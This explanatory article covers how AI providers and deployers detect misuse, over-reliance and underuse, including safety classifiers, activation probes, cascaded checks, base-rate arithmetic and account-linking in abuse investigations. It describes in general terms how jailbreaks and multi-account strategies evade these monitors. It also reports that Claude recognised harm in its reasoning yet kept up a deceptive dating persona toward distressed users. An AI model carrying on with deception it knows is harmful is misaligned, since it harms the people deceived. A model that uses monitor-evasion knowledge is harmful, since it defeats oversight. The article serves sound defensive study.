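# Detecting and predicting misuse, over-reliance and underuse of deployed AI systems

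## What misuse, over-reliance and underuse mean

An AI system that works as its makers intended can still do harm, or fail to help, because of how people use it. Misuse is using the system to harm others or in ways its makers forbid. Over-reliance is accepting its output when it is wrong, or coming to depend on the system to one's own harm. Underuse is not using the system when it would have helped. The companies that make AI systems and the organisations that deploy them try to detect all three, and sometimes to predict them. They need different evidence for each, partly because the three are defined differently.

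Misuse, over-reliance and underuse can all occur in the same office. For example, an insurer's claims department might use an AI assistant to read the papers in each claim, check the bills for errors and duplicates, and draft the letter telling the customer how much the insurer will pay. An outsider logs in with a password he stole from a clerk and has the assistant write letters in the insurer's style, asking customers to "confirm" their bank details. An employee approves a draft without reading it, although the assistant has misread a £1,200 repair bill as £12,000. A colleague who has never opened the assistant works through her claims by hand and pays a garage twice for the same repair, a duplicate the assistant would have caught.

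Two organisations can notice any of this. The provider is the company that supplies the AI system, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The deployer is the organisation that uses it, in this case the insurer. The EU's AI Act defines both terms. In the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, a deployer is any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use at home. "Operator" is a convenient word for whichever of the two runs and monitors the system, though the Act also applies it to importers and distributors.

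### The 1997 scheme and what became of its words

Research on these failures long predates chatbots. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley reviewed how people behave around automation, meaning machines that do work a person did or could do. They sorted that behaviour into four categories.

"Use" was a person's voluntary choice to switch the automation on or off. "Misuse" was over-reliance, in which people trusted the automation too much and so monitored it badly or made biased decisions. "Disuse" was neglect of automation, commonly caused by false alarms. "Abuse" was when designers automated a function, and managers introduced the result, "without due regard for the consequences for human performance". The human job then became a by-product of the automation, made up of whatever tasks were left.

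Parasuraman and Riley also argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If the insurer's managers gave each clerk more drafts than anyone could read in a day, they are partly responsible when a clerk approves one unread, but someone looking for bad users would find only the clerk's name in the record.

Nobody in this scheme has to intend harm. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes misuse as what happens when people "inadvertently violate critical assumptions" and rely on automation inappropriately. One of its examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The paper's example of disuse is probably more typical. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost part of the benefit.

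AI companies now use "misuse" and "abuse" for the actions of people who set out to cause harm or who break the provider's rules. In 1997 the misuser was a well-meaning pilot, and the abuser was the pilot's employer or the engineer who designed the cockpit. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, defined misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm "against the intent of the developer", and summed up what drives the risk as "The user is an adversary". Over-reliance is not one of their four areas of risk. The misread repair bill would fall, if anywhere, under "mistakes", their name for harm that the system causes without realising it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers harms from scams to weapons development, and uses "abusing AI" in the same sense as misuse. Microsoft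 calls its search for customers who may be breaking its code of conduct "abuse monitoring".

The older sense is still in use, which makes the literature easy to misread. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), a study of US service members who searched sonar images for undersea threats, uses "misuse" for unwarranted over-reliance and "disuse" for underuse. A 2026 medical review, *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer*, instead calls excessive trust in AI recommendations "automation bias" and undue rejection of them "algorithmic aversion". European law uses "misuse" in another sense. In the European Commission's text of the Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour.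 This could include a well-meaning clerk asking the claims assistant whether a customer's injury sounds serious.

The least confusing policy is to keep "misuse" for use that harms others or breaks the operator's rules, and to give the 1997 ideas more literal names.

| 1997 term | Meaning in 1997 | Clearer term today | What AI companies mean by the old word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Choosing to switch automation on or off | Use | The same, loosely |
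| Misuse | Relying on automation when one should not | Over-reliance | Harmful or forbidden use |
| Disuse | Neglecting automation that would help | Underuse | No special meaning |
| Abuse | Automating work without regard for the people who must work with it | Automation abuse | Harmful or forbidden use |

### How the three failures differ

Intent usually separates misuse from over-reliance and underuse. The outsider at the insurer wants the customers' money. The employee who approves the draft wants to clear his queue, and his colleague wants to get her claims right by the method she trusts. Intent is a less reliable guide when misuse consists only of breaking a rule. A clerk who pastes customer files into a tool that her employer has banned has misused it, though she may only be in a hurry.

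The three problems also harm different people. Misuse mostly hurts outsiders, here the customers who give up their bank details, but it also hurts the clerk whose name is on the login. Over-reliance hurts whoever bears the error, which is the company in the insurer's case, would be a patient in a hospital, and may be the user when someone has come to depend on a chatbot. The harm from underuse is easy to overlook because it is a benefit that never arrived. For example, the garage that was paid twice is unlikely to report the extra payment.

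The most important difference is what counts as proof. Operators judge misuse by purpose and content, so they don't have to check whether the assistant was accurate. The outsider's letters are evidence of fraud whether the assistant wrote them well or badly. When Microsoft monitors for misuse, it considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and outputs, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour looks intentional. It counts repeated attempts to get around the model's safeguards as a sign of intent. Purpose can be hard to infer from the text because many requests are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, drafting letters in the insurer's style is also the clerk's ordinary job.

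Whether the employee over-relied on the system depends on whether the draft they approved was accurate. The click that approves it looks the same whether the draft said £1,200 or £12,000. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people take advice from AI, and defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice, case by case, and acting on the difference. Counting how often people agree with the system doesn't measure any of these, and the review excluded studies that had measured only agreement or changes of mind.

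Someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will get good results, but Raees and Papangelis do not regard this as appropriate reliance, since the person is merely complying. The employee at the insurer may have approved hundreds of correct drafts unread before the wrong one. The results would not have revealed this habit until the assistant made a mistake.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments in which participants looked at about 200 slides of army terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. Roughly half the slides contained one. Participants first saw a computer aid's answer, which was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. They erred with probability 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it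 was right, so they were more likely to follow bad advice than to reject good advice. The researchers could calculate these error rates only because they knew which slides contained a soldier.

In related experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the aid's, then chose whose answers would decide a small reward. Even among those who had learned that the aid was far better than they were, 81% chose their own. The two sets of results are not strictly comparable, since one measures errors slide by slide and the other a single choice about a reward. Still, with much the same task and the same kind of aid, Dzindolet and colleagues found people leaning towards over-reliance in one arrangement and underuse in the other, which is evidence against treating either failure as a fixed trait of the user.

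Underuse is even harder to prove than under-reliance, which leaves a trace because the system gave advice and someone rejected it. Underuse is the broader pattern of not using a system, or regularly ignoring it, where it would help. For the colleague who never opened the assistant, there is no advice to compare with her decisions. To show that the tool would have helped, somebody has to run it on her old claims and check the results against what the insurer actually owed. If the tool makes more mistakes than she does, she was right not to use it.

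Over-reliance can also leave no record. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a 2026 paper that still uses the 1997 terms, distinguishes commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A log of accepted recommendations would include commission errors but not omission errors.

The provider and the deployer each hold part of the evidence. The provider can usually examine prompts and outputs, which contain most of what it needs to recognise a fraudulent letter. However, Microsoft lets some customers with highly confidential data opt out of human review, and warns that detection may then be less accurate. The provider rarely knows whether the repair cost £1,200, but the insurer has the original bill. The insurer may also have usage records, which log when staff opened the assistant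 and what they accepted, edited or overrode. The deployer therefore tends to hold the evidence of over-reliance and underuse. A provider may notice that the insurer's staff use few of their accounts, but it cannot tell from this what staff who don't use the assistant do instead, or how well they do it.

Even for misuse, the provider's view can mislead. Anthropic investigated attackers who had stolen its customers' API keys, the codes that let a customer's software call the model. A stolen key gives an attacker "cover", among other things, because the activity appears to come from the key's rightful owner. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and blended his traffic with the owners'. At the insurer, the provider would see suspicious letters under a clerk's name and, with nothing else to go on, would suspect the wrong person. The insurer could establish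 that the clerk was at home asleep, but that fact alone would not identify a suspect.

An outsider who misuses an AI assistant has good reason to hide it, and he will change his methods if he learns what gives him away. An employee who over-relies on the assistant often has nothing to hide, because he does not know that he has made a mistake. He gains a reason to hide his reliance once somebody asks whether he read the assistant's draft. An employee who underuses the assistant has no reason to hide it unless her employer requires her to use it. She may then open it every morning and ignore it.

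People also hide ordinary use. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) studied 897 users of generative AI and added a category to an existing list of harms to cover reprimands, and possible material consequences, from an employer or instructor over unsanctioned use. A clerk who fears a reprimand may turn to a private chatbot account that her employer cannot see. Her employer's records would then show no AI use, and any over-reliance would go undetected.

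### The vocabulary of detection

Operators who screen large numbers of conversations start with software. A classifier is a program that scores text or behaviour for signs of a given category, such as fraud. A flag is an automatic mark that a conversation or account needs a closer look and may need action. At Microsoft, a second review by another AI model or an employee helps confirm or correct the first result before the company acts against a customer.

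Four quantities describe how well such a detector works:

- The base rate is how common the thing looked for is among everything examined.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with precision. An honest customer cares about the false-positive rate, which is the chance that a harmless conversation gets flagged, while a reviewer cares about precision, which is the chance that a flagged conversation is a real case. When the base rate is very low, most flags can be false even if the detector seldom flags a harmless conversation. Recall is the hardest to establish in live use because nobody has a list of the frauds that went unflagged.

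Parasuraman and Riley wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that the fault often lies with whoever balanced false alarms against missed cases without considering how rare the condition was. Staff who review misuse flags may likewise start to skim them if nearly every flag they open is false.

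## Detecting misuse in a single conversation

A provider first checks a single exchange, meaning a user's prompt and the model's response. At the insurer, this could be the outsider's request for a letter about bank details and the letter the assistant wrote. Software has to judge the exchange in seconds because the user sees the response as the model writes it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed figures on their checks for help with weapons and cyberattacks. These checks are among the most elaborate in use, and a request for a scam letter may well go through simpler ones.

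### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a graduate student asks a chatbot why the respiratory virus in her cell cultures keeps dying. The model may decline, since its developers train it to refuse some requests. But people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer anyway, so providers also use separate classifiers to monitor the conversation.

Anthropic's early system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and what to block. Judging the response on its own proved to be a weakness, because an answer can look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which continuously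 judges the response in light of the prompt as the model writes.

Anthropic and OpenAI also look inside the model. For every token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small formula that turns those numbers into a score:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights learned from examples, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the activations more closely resemble those from harmful exchanges. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using the openly available Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about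 8 billion.

Training a probe is complicated because the probe has to score every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may begin innocently. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word could not trigger an alarm. They also weighted the training toward the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it could score a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. The probe missed the fewest attacks when they used both methods.

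A flag from one of these checks is usually not the final decision. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with a family of models, describes a system that pauses the text on the user's screen if the model's activations suggest that harmful content is coming. A separate check then examines the text, and the system either resumes or blocks it.

OpenAI also scans all conversations in two tiers. A fast classifier first checks only whether the content concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about safety rules, identifies which kind of threat, if any, the content falls under and blocks high-risk responses. The student's question would certainly reach the second tier, and she might not get an answer. OpenAI gives "troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment" as an example of the help it restricts for ordinary users.

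The bluntest response to a flagged request is to block it. When a request to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, is flagged, the less capable Opus 5 answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this a "fallback". The student would still get help, though from a weaker model. A provider can also allow the exchange and count the flag towards a later review of the account.

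### Why the cheap check comes first

Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of compute, and nearly every exchange is harmless. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the usual solution to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that used little compute rejected the vast majority of negative examples and left the doubtful ones to layers that used more.

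Staging also lets the first check be oversensitive, because a flag only sends the exchange on for a closer look. If a flag meant a refusal, the first check could flag only a tiny share of traffic before users began to complain. Because it can be oversensitive, a weak program that uses little compute is good enough for the first check.

Anthropic found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the model being guarded, and that they worked well as a first stage. It cautioned that nobody had yet tested them enough against attackers who adapt. Cunningham and colleagues have since done much of that testing by having people attack four designs. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions, each in at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

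| Design | Computing cost, relative to the oldest design | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and response | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

In the last design, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's and the classifier's scores with nearly equal weight. The 2025 system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, and Anthropic says the new one adds about 1%.

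The security gains are less certain because serious weaknesses were so rare. The last row is based on a single weakness, found in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest design's rate, testers would have found about four, so luck could explain much of the difference. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined. Testers found 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest design's rate. This comparison is still imperfect because the rewards and questions changed between rounds.

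Refusal rates need the same care, because the sevenfold gap between Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% and the 2025 system's 0.38% rests partly on a small sample. The 0.38% represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. In their own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the new system refused slightly more than the two designs that came between them. The probe's main benefit was a much lower running cost at a similar refusal rate.

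None of those figures measures recall, but OpenAI did publish recall for GPT-5.6, using specialist-checked test cases that it had chosen to be difficult. The whole system flagged 94.8% of the biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI gave no false-positive rate for the same monitor, so outsiders can't calculate its precision.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measures both kinds of error with BioTIER, a test that mixes benign, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives SecureBio's results for two of OpenAI's flagship models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests it should have refused and allowed 99% of the benign ones. Its successor, Astra, refused 82.9% and allowed 95.3%, so the share of benign requests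 refused rose from 1% to almost 5%.

The gap between that 5% and Anthropic's 0.05% comes mostly from which questions each organization counted. SecureBio measured refusals among biology questions, while Anthropic measured them among all questions to Claude, most of which have nothing to do with viruses. The average over all traffic can therefore look negligible even if a virologist runs into the filter every week.

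People sometimes get past these systems. The UK government's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours. It had access to the safeguards' inner workings that real attackers would lack. OpenAI worked to fix the vulnerabilities the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones. Recall on a fixed set of test cases therefore probably overstates recall against a determined attacker.

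### What happens when misuse is rare

When misuse is rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag mostly harmless exchanges. Suppose 1,000 of 100 million exchanges are misuse. A detector with 95% recall flags 950 of those. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 100,000 harmless exchanges. Only 950 of the roughly 100,950 flagged exchanges are then misuse, a precision of just under 1%.

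If all the flagged exchanges go through a second check that keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 855 true flags and about 1,000 false ones remain. Precision rises to about 46%, but recall, the share of misuse caught, falls from 95% to 85.5%.

The second check makes such a difference because it multiplies odds that the first has already raised. Before either check, the odds that an exchange is misuse are about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the check's recall divided by its false-positive rate. That factor is 950 for the first check, which raises the odds to about 1 to 105, and 90 for the second, which raises them to about 1 to 1.2. Neither check would be enough alone.

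The false-flag rates multiply only if the two checks err independently. A second check that flags 1% of ordinary harmless exchanges may flag far more of those the first check wrongly flagged, because they are harder to classify. The student's virus question could trigger both checks for the same reason. If the second check kept 20% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 20,000 would remain and precision would be about 4%. If it repeated all of the first check's false flags, it would add work without improving precision.

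Two checks can also miss the same cases. OpenAI reported that in cybersecurity, its prompt check caught 74.9% of cases and its response check caught 79.8%, but the whole system missed 19.4%. If the checks missed cases independently, and a case counted as caught when either check flagged it, the system would have missed only about 5%. The published figures don't show exactly how OpenAI combined the checks, but both seem to miss largely the same cases.

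Combining different kinds of detector seems to help. Cunningham and colleagues tested pairs of detectors on attack attempts. The scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and the mixed pair let fewer attacks through. This is good evidence that the probe and the classifier miss different attacks. It is weaker evidence about false alarms, because the attempts did not come from honest scientists. The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

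The figure of 1,000 in 100 million is an assumption, since neither company has published a base rate for this kind of misuse. But real refusal rates lead to a similar conclusion. If Anthropic's newer system refuses 0.05% of 100 million exchanges, it refuses 50,000. Even if those included all 1,000 cases of misuse, 98% of the refusals would fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

Whether a precision of 2% is acceptable depends on what a flag leads to. It is tolerable for an automatic fallback to a weaker model, because a weaker answer does an honest user little harm. It could not justify closing accounts, so a ban needs further evidence.

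### When the honest and the dishonest ask for the same thing

Some false flags are ordinary mistakes, and better classifiers remove them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. In August 2026, it rewrote the classifier's rules to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about their symptoms or lab results benefited most.

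Some of the remaining refusals are deliberate. Anthropic keeps a safety margin by refusing requests that are very probably harmless but close to prohibited ones. It chose a wider margin when it released Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, and accepted that this would block some benign work.

A classifier that reads only the conversation must give identical text the same score, whoever sent it, and greater accuracy cannot change this. If 500 people ask an identical question about a toxin and one of them means harm, the provider must either refuse the 499 who mean no harm or help the one who does.

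Biology has many such questions. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on the snake venom components that make a victim's blood pressure drop sharply.

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of working biologists whose use of Claude had worried the company. It withheld their names and countries and did not accuse any of them of intending harm.

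In two of the cases, the classifiers worked as Anthropic intended. In one, a classifier blocked a request involving a grant application. The proposed research would make the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, spread more easily and escape the immune system. The text alone might have passed for vaccine research, but Anthropic investigated partly because a military institute was to do the work. In the other case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the stronger models had classifiers, the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

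The other three researchers met little or no resistance. One used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on the genes that orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, use to disable the immune system. The classifier let the request through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, but knowing which genes disable the immune system is just as useful to somebody who wants to preserve or strengthen that effect.

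Another built an atlas of venom toxins and a program to optimise them. The goal was new painkillers and antidepressants, but the atlas also covered toxins that cause paralysis. The last redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins only vaguely in its progress reports.

Anthropic wrote that the two toxin projects passed its classifier "by design". It had built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. The biological work drew Anthropic's attention to the accounts, but its stated reason for banning them was that the users were accessing Claude from countries where it does not offer the service.

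Anthropic chose to publish these five cases, so they cannot show how common such work is. In a wider search, the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A classifier strict enough to stop the few worrying ones would also have stopped much of the rest.

### Checking the person instead of the text

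Anthropic concluded that in highly technical dual-use fields "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The provider would verify researchers' identities and institutional backing, and keep enough data to detect misuse. Filters would still restrict the most dangerous content.

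The argument is partly right, because the text lacks facts about the sender. But an institution's name does not establish the sender's intent either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their research was basic or defensive. They might all have passed an identity check in good faith. Somebody can also steal a verified user's login, a risk that OpenAI includes in its planning.

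OpenAI already runs Trusted Access for Biology Research for vetted organisations. It reviews their intended use and continues to monitor them. According to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI provides a specialised biology model only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners with strong security. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals looser biology filters on some of its models.

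*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a similar division in cybersecurity at Anthropic. The company's most capable models outright block clearly prohibited requests, such as requests for ransomware. A Cyber Verification Program handles riskier work that both attackers and defenders do.

Verification can greatly change how much help a user gets. OpenAI tested Astra on requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program showing that a security flaw is real, which defenders use to decide what to fix first. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks under the ordinary safeguards and 92% with the access that OpenAI gives vetted defenders. For a security researcher, being approved for that access matters far more than any improvement in the classifier.

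These restrictions also hinder legitimate users who don't have special access. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned before the model's release that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. Individuals can apply to OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, but its biology programme is for organisations, so an independent biologist has no obvious way to get access.

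Even an established laboratory may have to wait for access to stronger models. In August 2026, Anthropic offered verified academic and non-profit lab leaders a plan they could share with their researchers, but limited those in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models. It was working with the US government on access to its stronger Mythos-class models and had only begun to enrol participants.

The delay holds back science, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports work typical of early drug development, done with Mythos and Opus models. When it appeared, Anthropic was still blocking life-science research in its most capable model. Some researchers who are refused will go to another provider. The platform behind the chikungunya application served dozens of life scientists, and its developer set it to send a competitor's model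 the requests that Claude would refuse. A company's filter limits only what its own models contribute, and a researcher may be able to get much more help elsewhere.

The text of a single request can also be too little to identify misuse in areas other than biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI tests its models on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals a harmful purpose, though the conversation as a whole can. Astra handled these better than earlier models, and OpenAI also tested it with a safeguard that combines warning signs from a user's other conversations. In its planning for cyberattacks, OpenAI assumes that a user may spread individually permissible steps across several sessions and accounts, so a check limited to one exchange could correctly classify every step and still miss the attack.

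## Detecting misuse spread over many conversations and accounts

In some misuse, no single exchange contains anything harmful. In April 2026, Anthropic found that an app studio in China was using Claude to run most of the profiles on a network of more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised its service as fully human. In two weeks, Claude handled about 2.36 million messages between more than 4,700 invented personas and at least 25,000 people.

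That is at most about 94 messages per person, or fewer than seven a day, which is unremarkable for two people getting to know each other. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, where customers know they are talking to a machine. The studio's customers didn't know this, and they were paying, since they had to refill their message quota with in-app coins. According to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the moneymaking was visible in any single exchange.

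That slightly overstates it. The studio told Claude never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for video calls. These instructions might make a reviewer suspicious, although a role-play company may also want its characters to stay in character. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued in character, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress. Still, no classifier could determine from one flirtatious message whether the recipient believed a person had written it.

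The clearer evidence came from outside the chats. The studio had also used Claude to build the apps, and Anthropic cites developer documents that describe features for getting past app-store reviewers. The studio recruited real people, about one for every three AI personas, to make the video calls that Claude could not. Models from other companies suggested replies for these workers and produced the profile pictures.

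OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam that was much easier to recognise. Scammers, very likely in Cambodia, persuaded Indonesian men to pay for a series of "tasks" on fake dating platforms. They also had ChatGPT write daily reports on their victims, with a "kill" value for the amount they hoped to take at the end. OpenAI would have had less evidence if the scammers had kept these records elsewhere. In isolated cases, users identified themselves, for instance by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice.

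### Signals from accounts, networks and timing

Providers also examine the accounts behind the conversations. Most of the signals they have described are weak individually, because honest customers produce them too.

Some signs of misuse are available before anyone types a prompt. In the May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group, which investigates hackers and propagandists, reported that a group linked to China had tried to use a script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Plenty of people cancel a subscription on the day they start it, so this history is suspicious only when a batch of accounts shares it. Disposable email addresses are also suspicious only in batches, since people use them to avoid advertising.

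Shared network infrastructure can connect accounts that have different names and payment details. Anthropic banned a Chinese operation that wrote government briefings on dissidents, and found a second group of the operation's accounts through infrastructure that both groups used. Such a link is weaker when many other people use the same connection. Anthropic noticed that two other surveillance cases involved the same exit node of a commercial VPN, a service that hides where its customers connect from. Thousands of unrelated customers may share such a node, so the match justifies little more than further investigation. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that providers analyse network data associated with aggregators, services that pool many AI accounts behind one connection.

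The timing and language of prompts can contradict a user's story. OpenAI investigated a few accounts that wrote emails for a supposed Hong Kong consulting firm, some of them to US officials. The users worked mostly during mainland Chinese business hours, which makes an American author less likely but can't distinguish Hong Kong from the mainland, since both are in the same time zone. The script they used was more informative, because they prompted ChatGPT in the simplified characters typical of the mainland, while people in Hong Kong typically use traditional ones.

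Volume is harder to interpret, since a large honest customer may send more requests than any criminal. It is more useful when combined with repeated prompt templates, meaning the same instructions attached to many different requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini, Google's model, reveal its full reasoning. The variety of tasks in the prompts suggested that somebody wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time. But almost every business that builds a product on a language model also repeats its instructions with each request, so the useful evidence is mainly what the template tells the model to do and which accounts share it.

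A sudden change in an account's behaviour may mean that someone has stolen it. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole AI keys from their victims and switched to using those keys for their own attacks. They used one key against other organisations for about three weeks, which suggests that nobody noticed the change quickly. SecurityBrief US, covering a Google report, described an intruder who entered a company's cloud account with an exposed access token, switched on AI services and asked for higher hardware quotas.

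At the insurer, the sign might be a clerk's account that usually produces 30 letters a day but produces 400 in one night. The insurer can explain this more easily than the provider because it knows whether a storm has just brought in hundreds of claims, and it can ask the clerk. Neither company would be likely to notice if the thief wrote only five letters a day.

Tips supply facts that aren't in any log. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets leads from partners and public sources as well as from its own detection tools and enforcement team. Google Threat Intelligence Group can sometimes find such facts itself. It saw one group use Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses, and soon afterwards saw the same group target all those accounts in a phishing campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector.

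Other AI companies can help detect misuse because criminals often divide their work among models from different companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that this was becoming more common. In the dating-app case, Anthropic passed its findings to the other companies whose models the criminals had used, each of which had presumably seen only pictures or short replies.

### How linked accounts become a case

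The distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba shows how linking conversations and accounts can help detect misuse. Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. Developers often do it legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic treats it as misuse when someone does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission.

Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges in this campaign between May and July 2026, the most it has measured in any campaign. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. That averages fewer than 860 per account, which a software team running AI agents could plausibly reach. The requests concerned software engineering and other long tasks, which honest customers also pay for.

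The accounts looked far less ordinary when viewed together. Each request contained a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and the operators saved the reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen models. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. When Anthropic banned the pool, the traffic quickly moved to another. The move is evidence that the pools had a common operator, because unrelated customers would have no reason to continue a stranger's work.

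Each signal raises the odds of misuse, just as successive checks on a single exchange do. Suppose the odds that a given account belongs to such a campaign are 1 to 10,000, and that a disposable address is 5 times as common among campaign accounts as among others, a virtual card 4 times and a known proxy network 20 times. If the signals are independent, an account with all three has odds 400 times higher, or 1 to 25, so it still probably doesn't belong to a campaign.

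If the account also sends the same unusual prompt, word for word, as thousands of others, and this is 1,000 times as common in the campaign as outside it, the odds become 40 to 1 in favour of guilt. The shared prompt provides most of the evidence, and nobody could have seen that it was shared by looking at one account.

The signals are probably not independent, though. Someone who cares about privacy may well use a disposable address, a virtual card and a proxy. If the three signals together multiply the odds by only 40, the final odds are 4 to 1, and one ban in five would be a mistake.

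Linking accounts also lets investigators apply what they learn about one account to the rest. If one user uploads an internal document that names his employer, the document may help identify the employer behind thousands of accounts. A mistaken link spreads wrong conclusions in the same way. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies, because all three used the same resellers. An account's membership in the pool therefore identified the resellers but not the company using the account.

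One account may carry requests from several people. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from its own customers in ten days, through a network of 5,380 accounts. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One was an engineer whose prompts contained working passwords from several large Chinese companies. An investigator who assumed one user per account would have blamed the account holder for the customers' requests.

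Anthropic says it attributes the campaign to Alibaba with high confidence. It describes how the accounts behaved in much more detail than how it identified the company behind them, so outsiders can better judge whether there was a coordinated campaign than whether Alibaba was responsible for it. Anthropic also competes with Alibaba, which is a reason to want more detailed evidence for the attribution.

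### A study of 832 banned accounts

Case reports describe operations one at a time, but Guru and colleagues compared 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose them from a larger set of banned accounts because they knew enough about each one to match its activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. They recorded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

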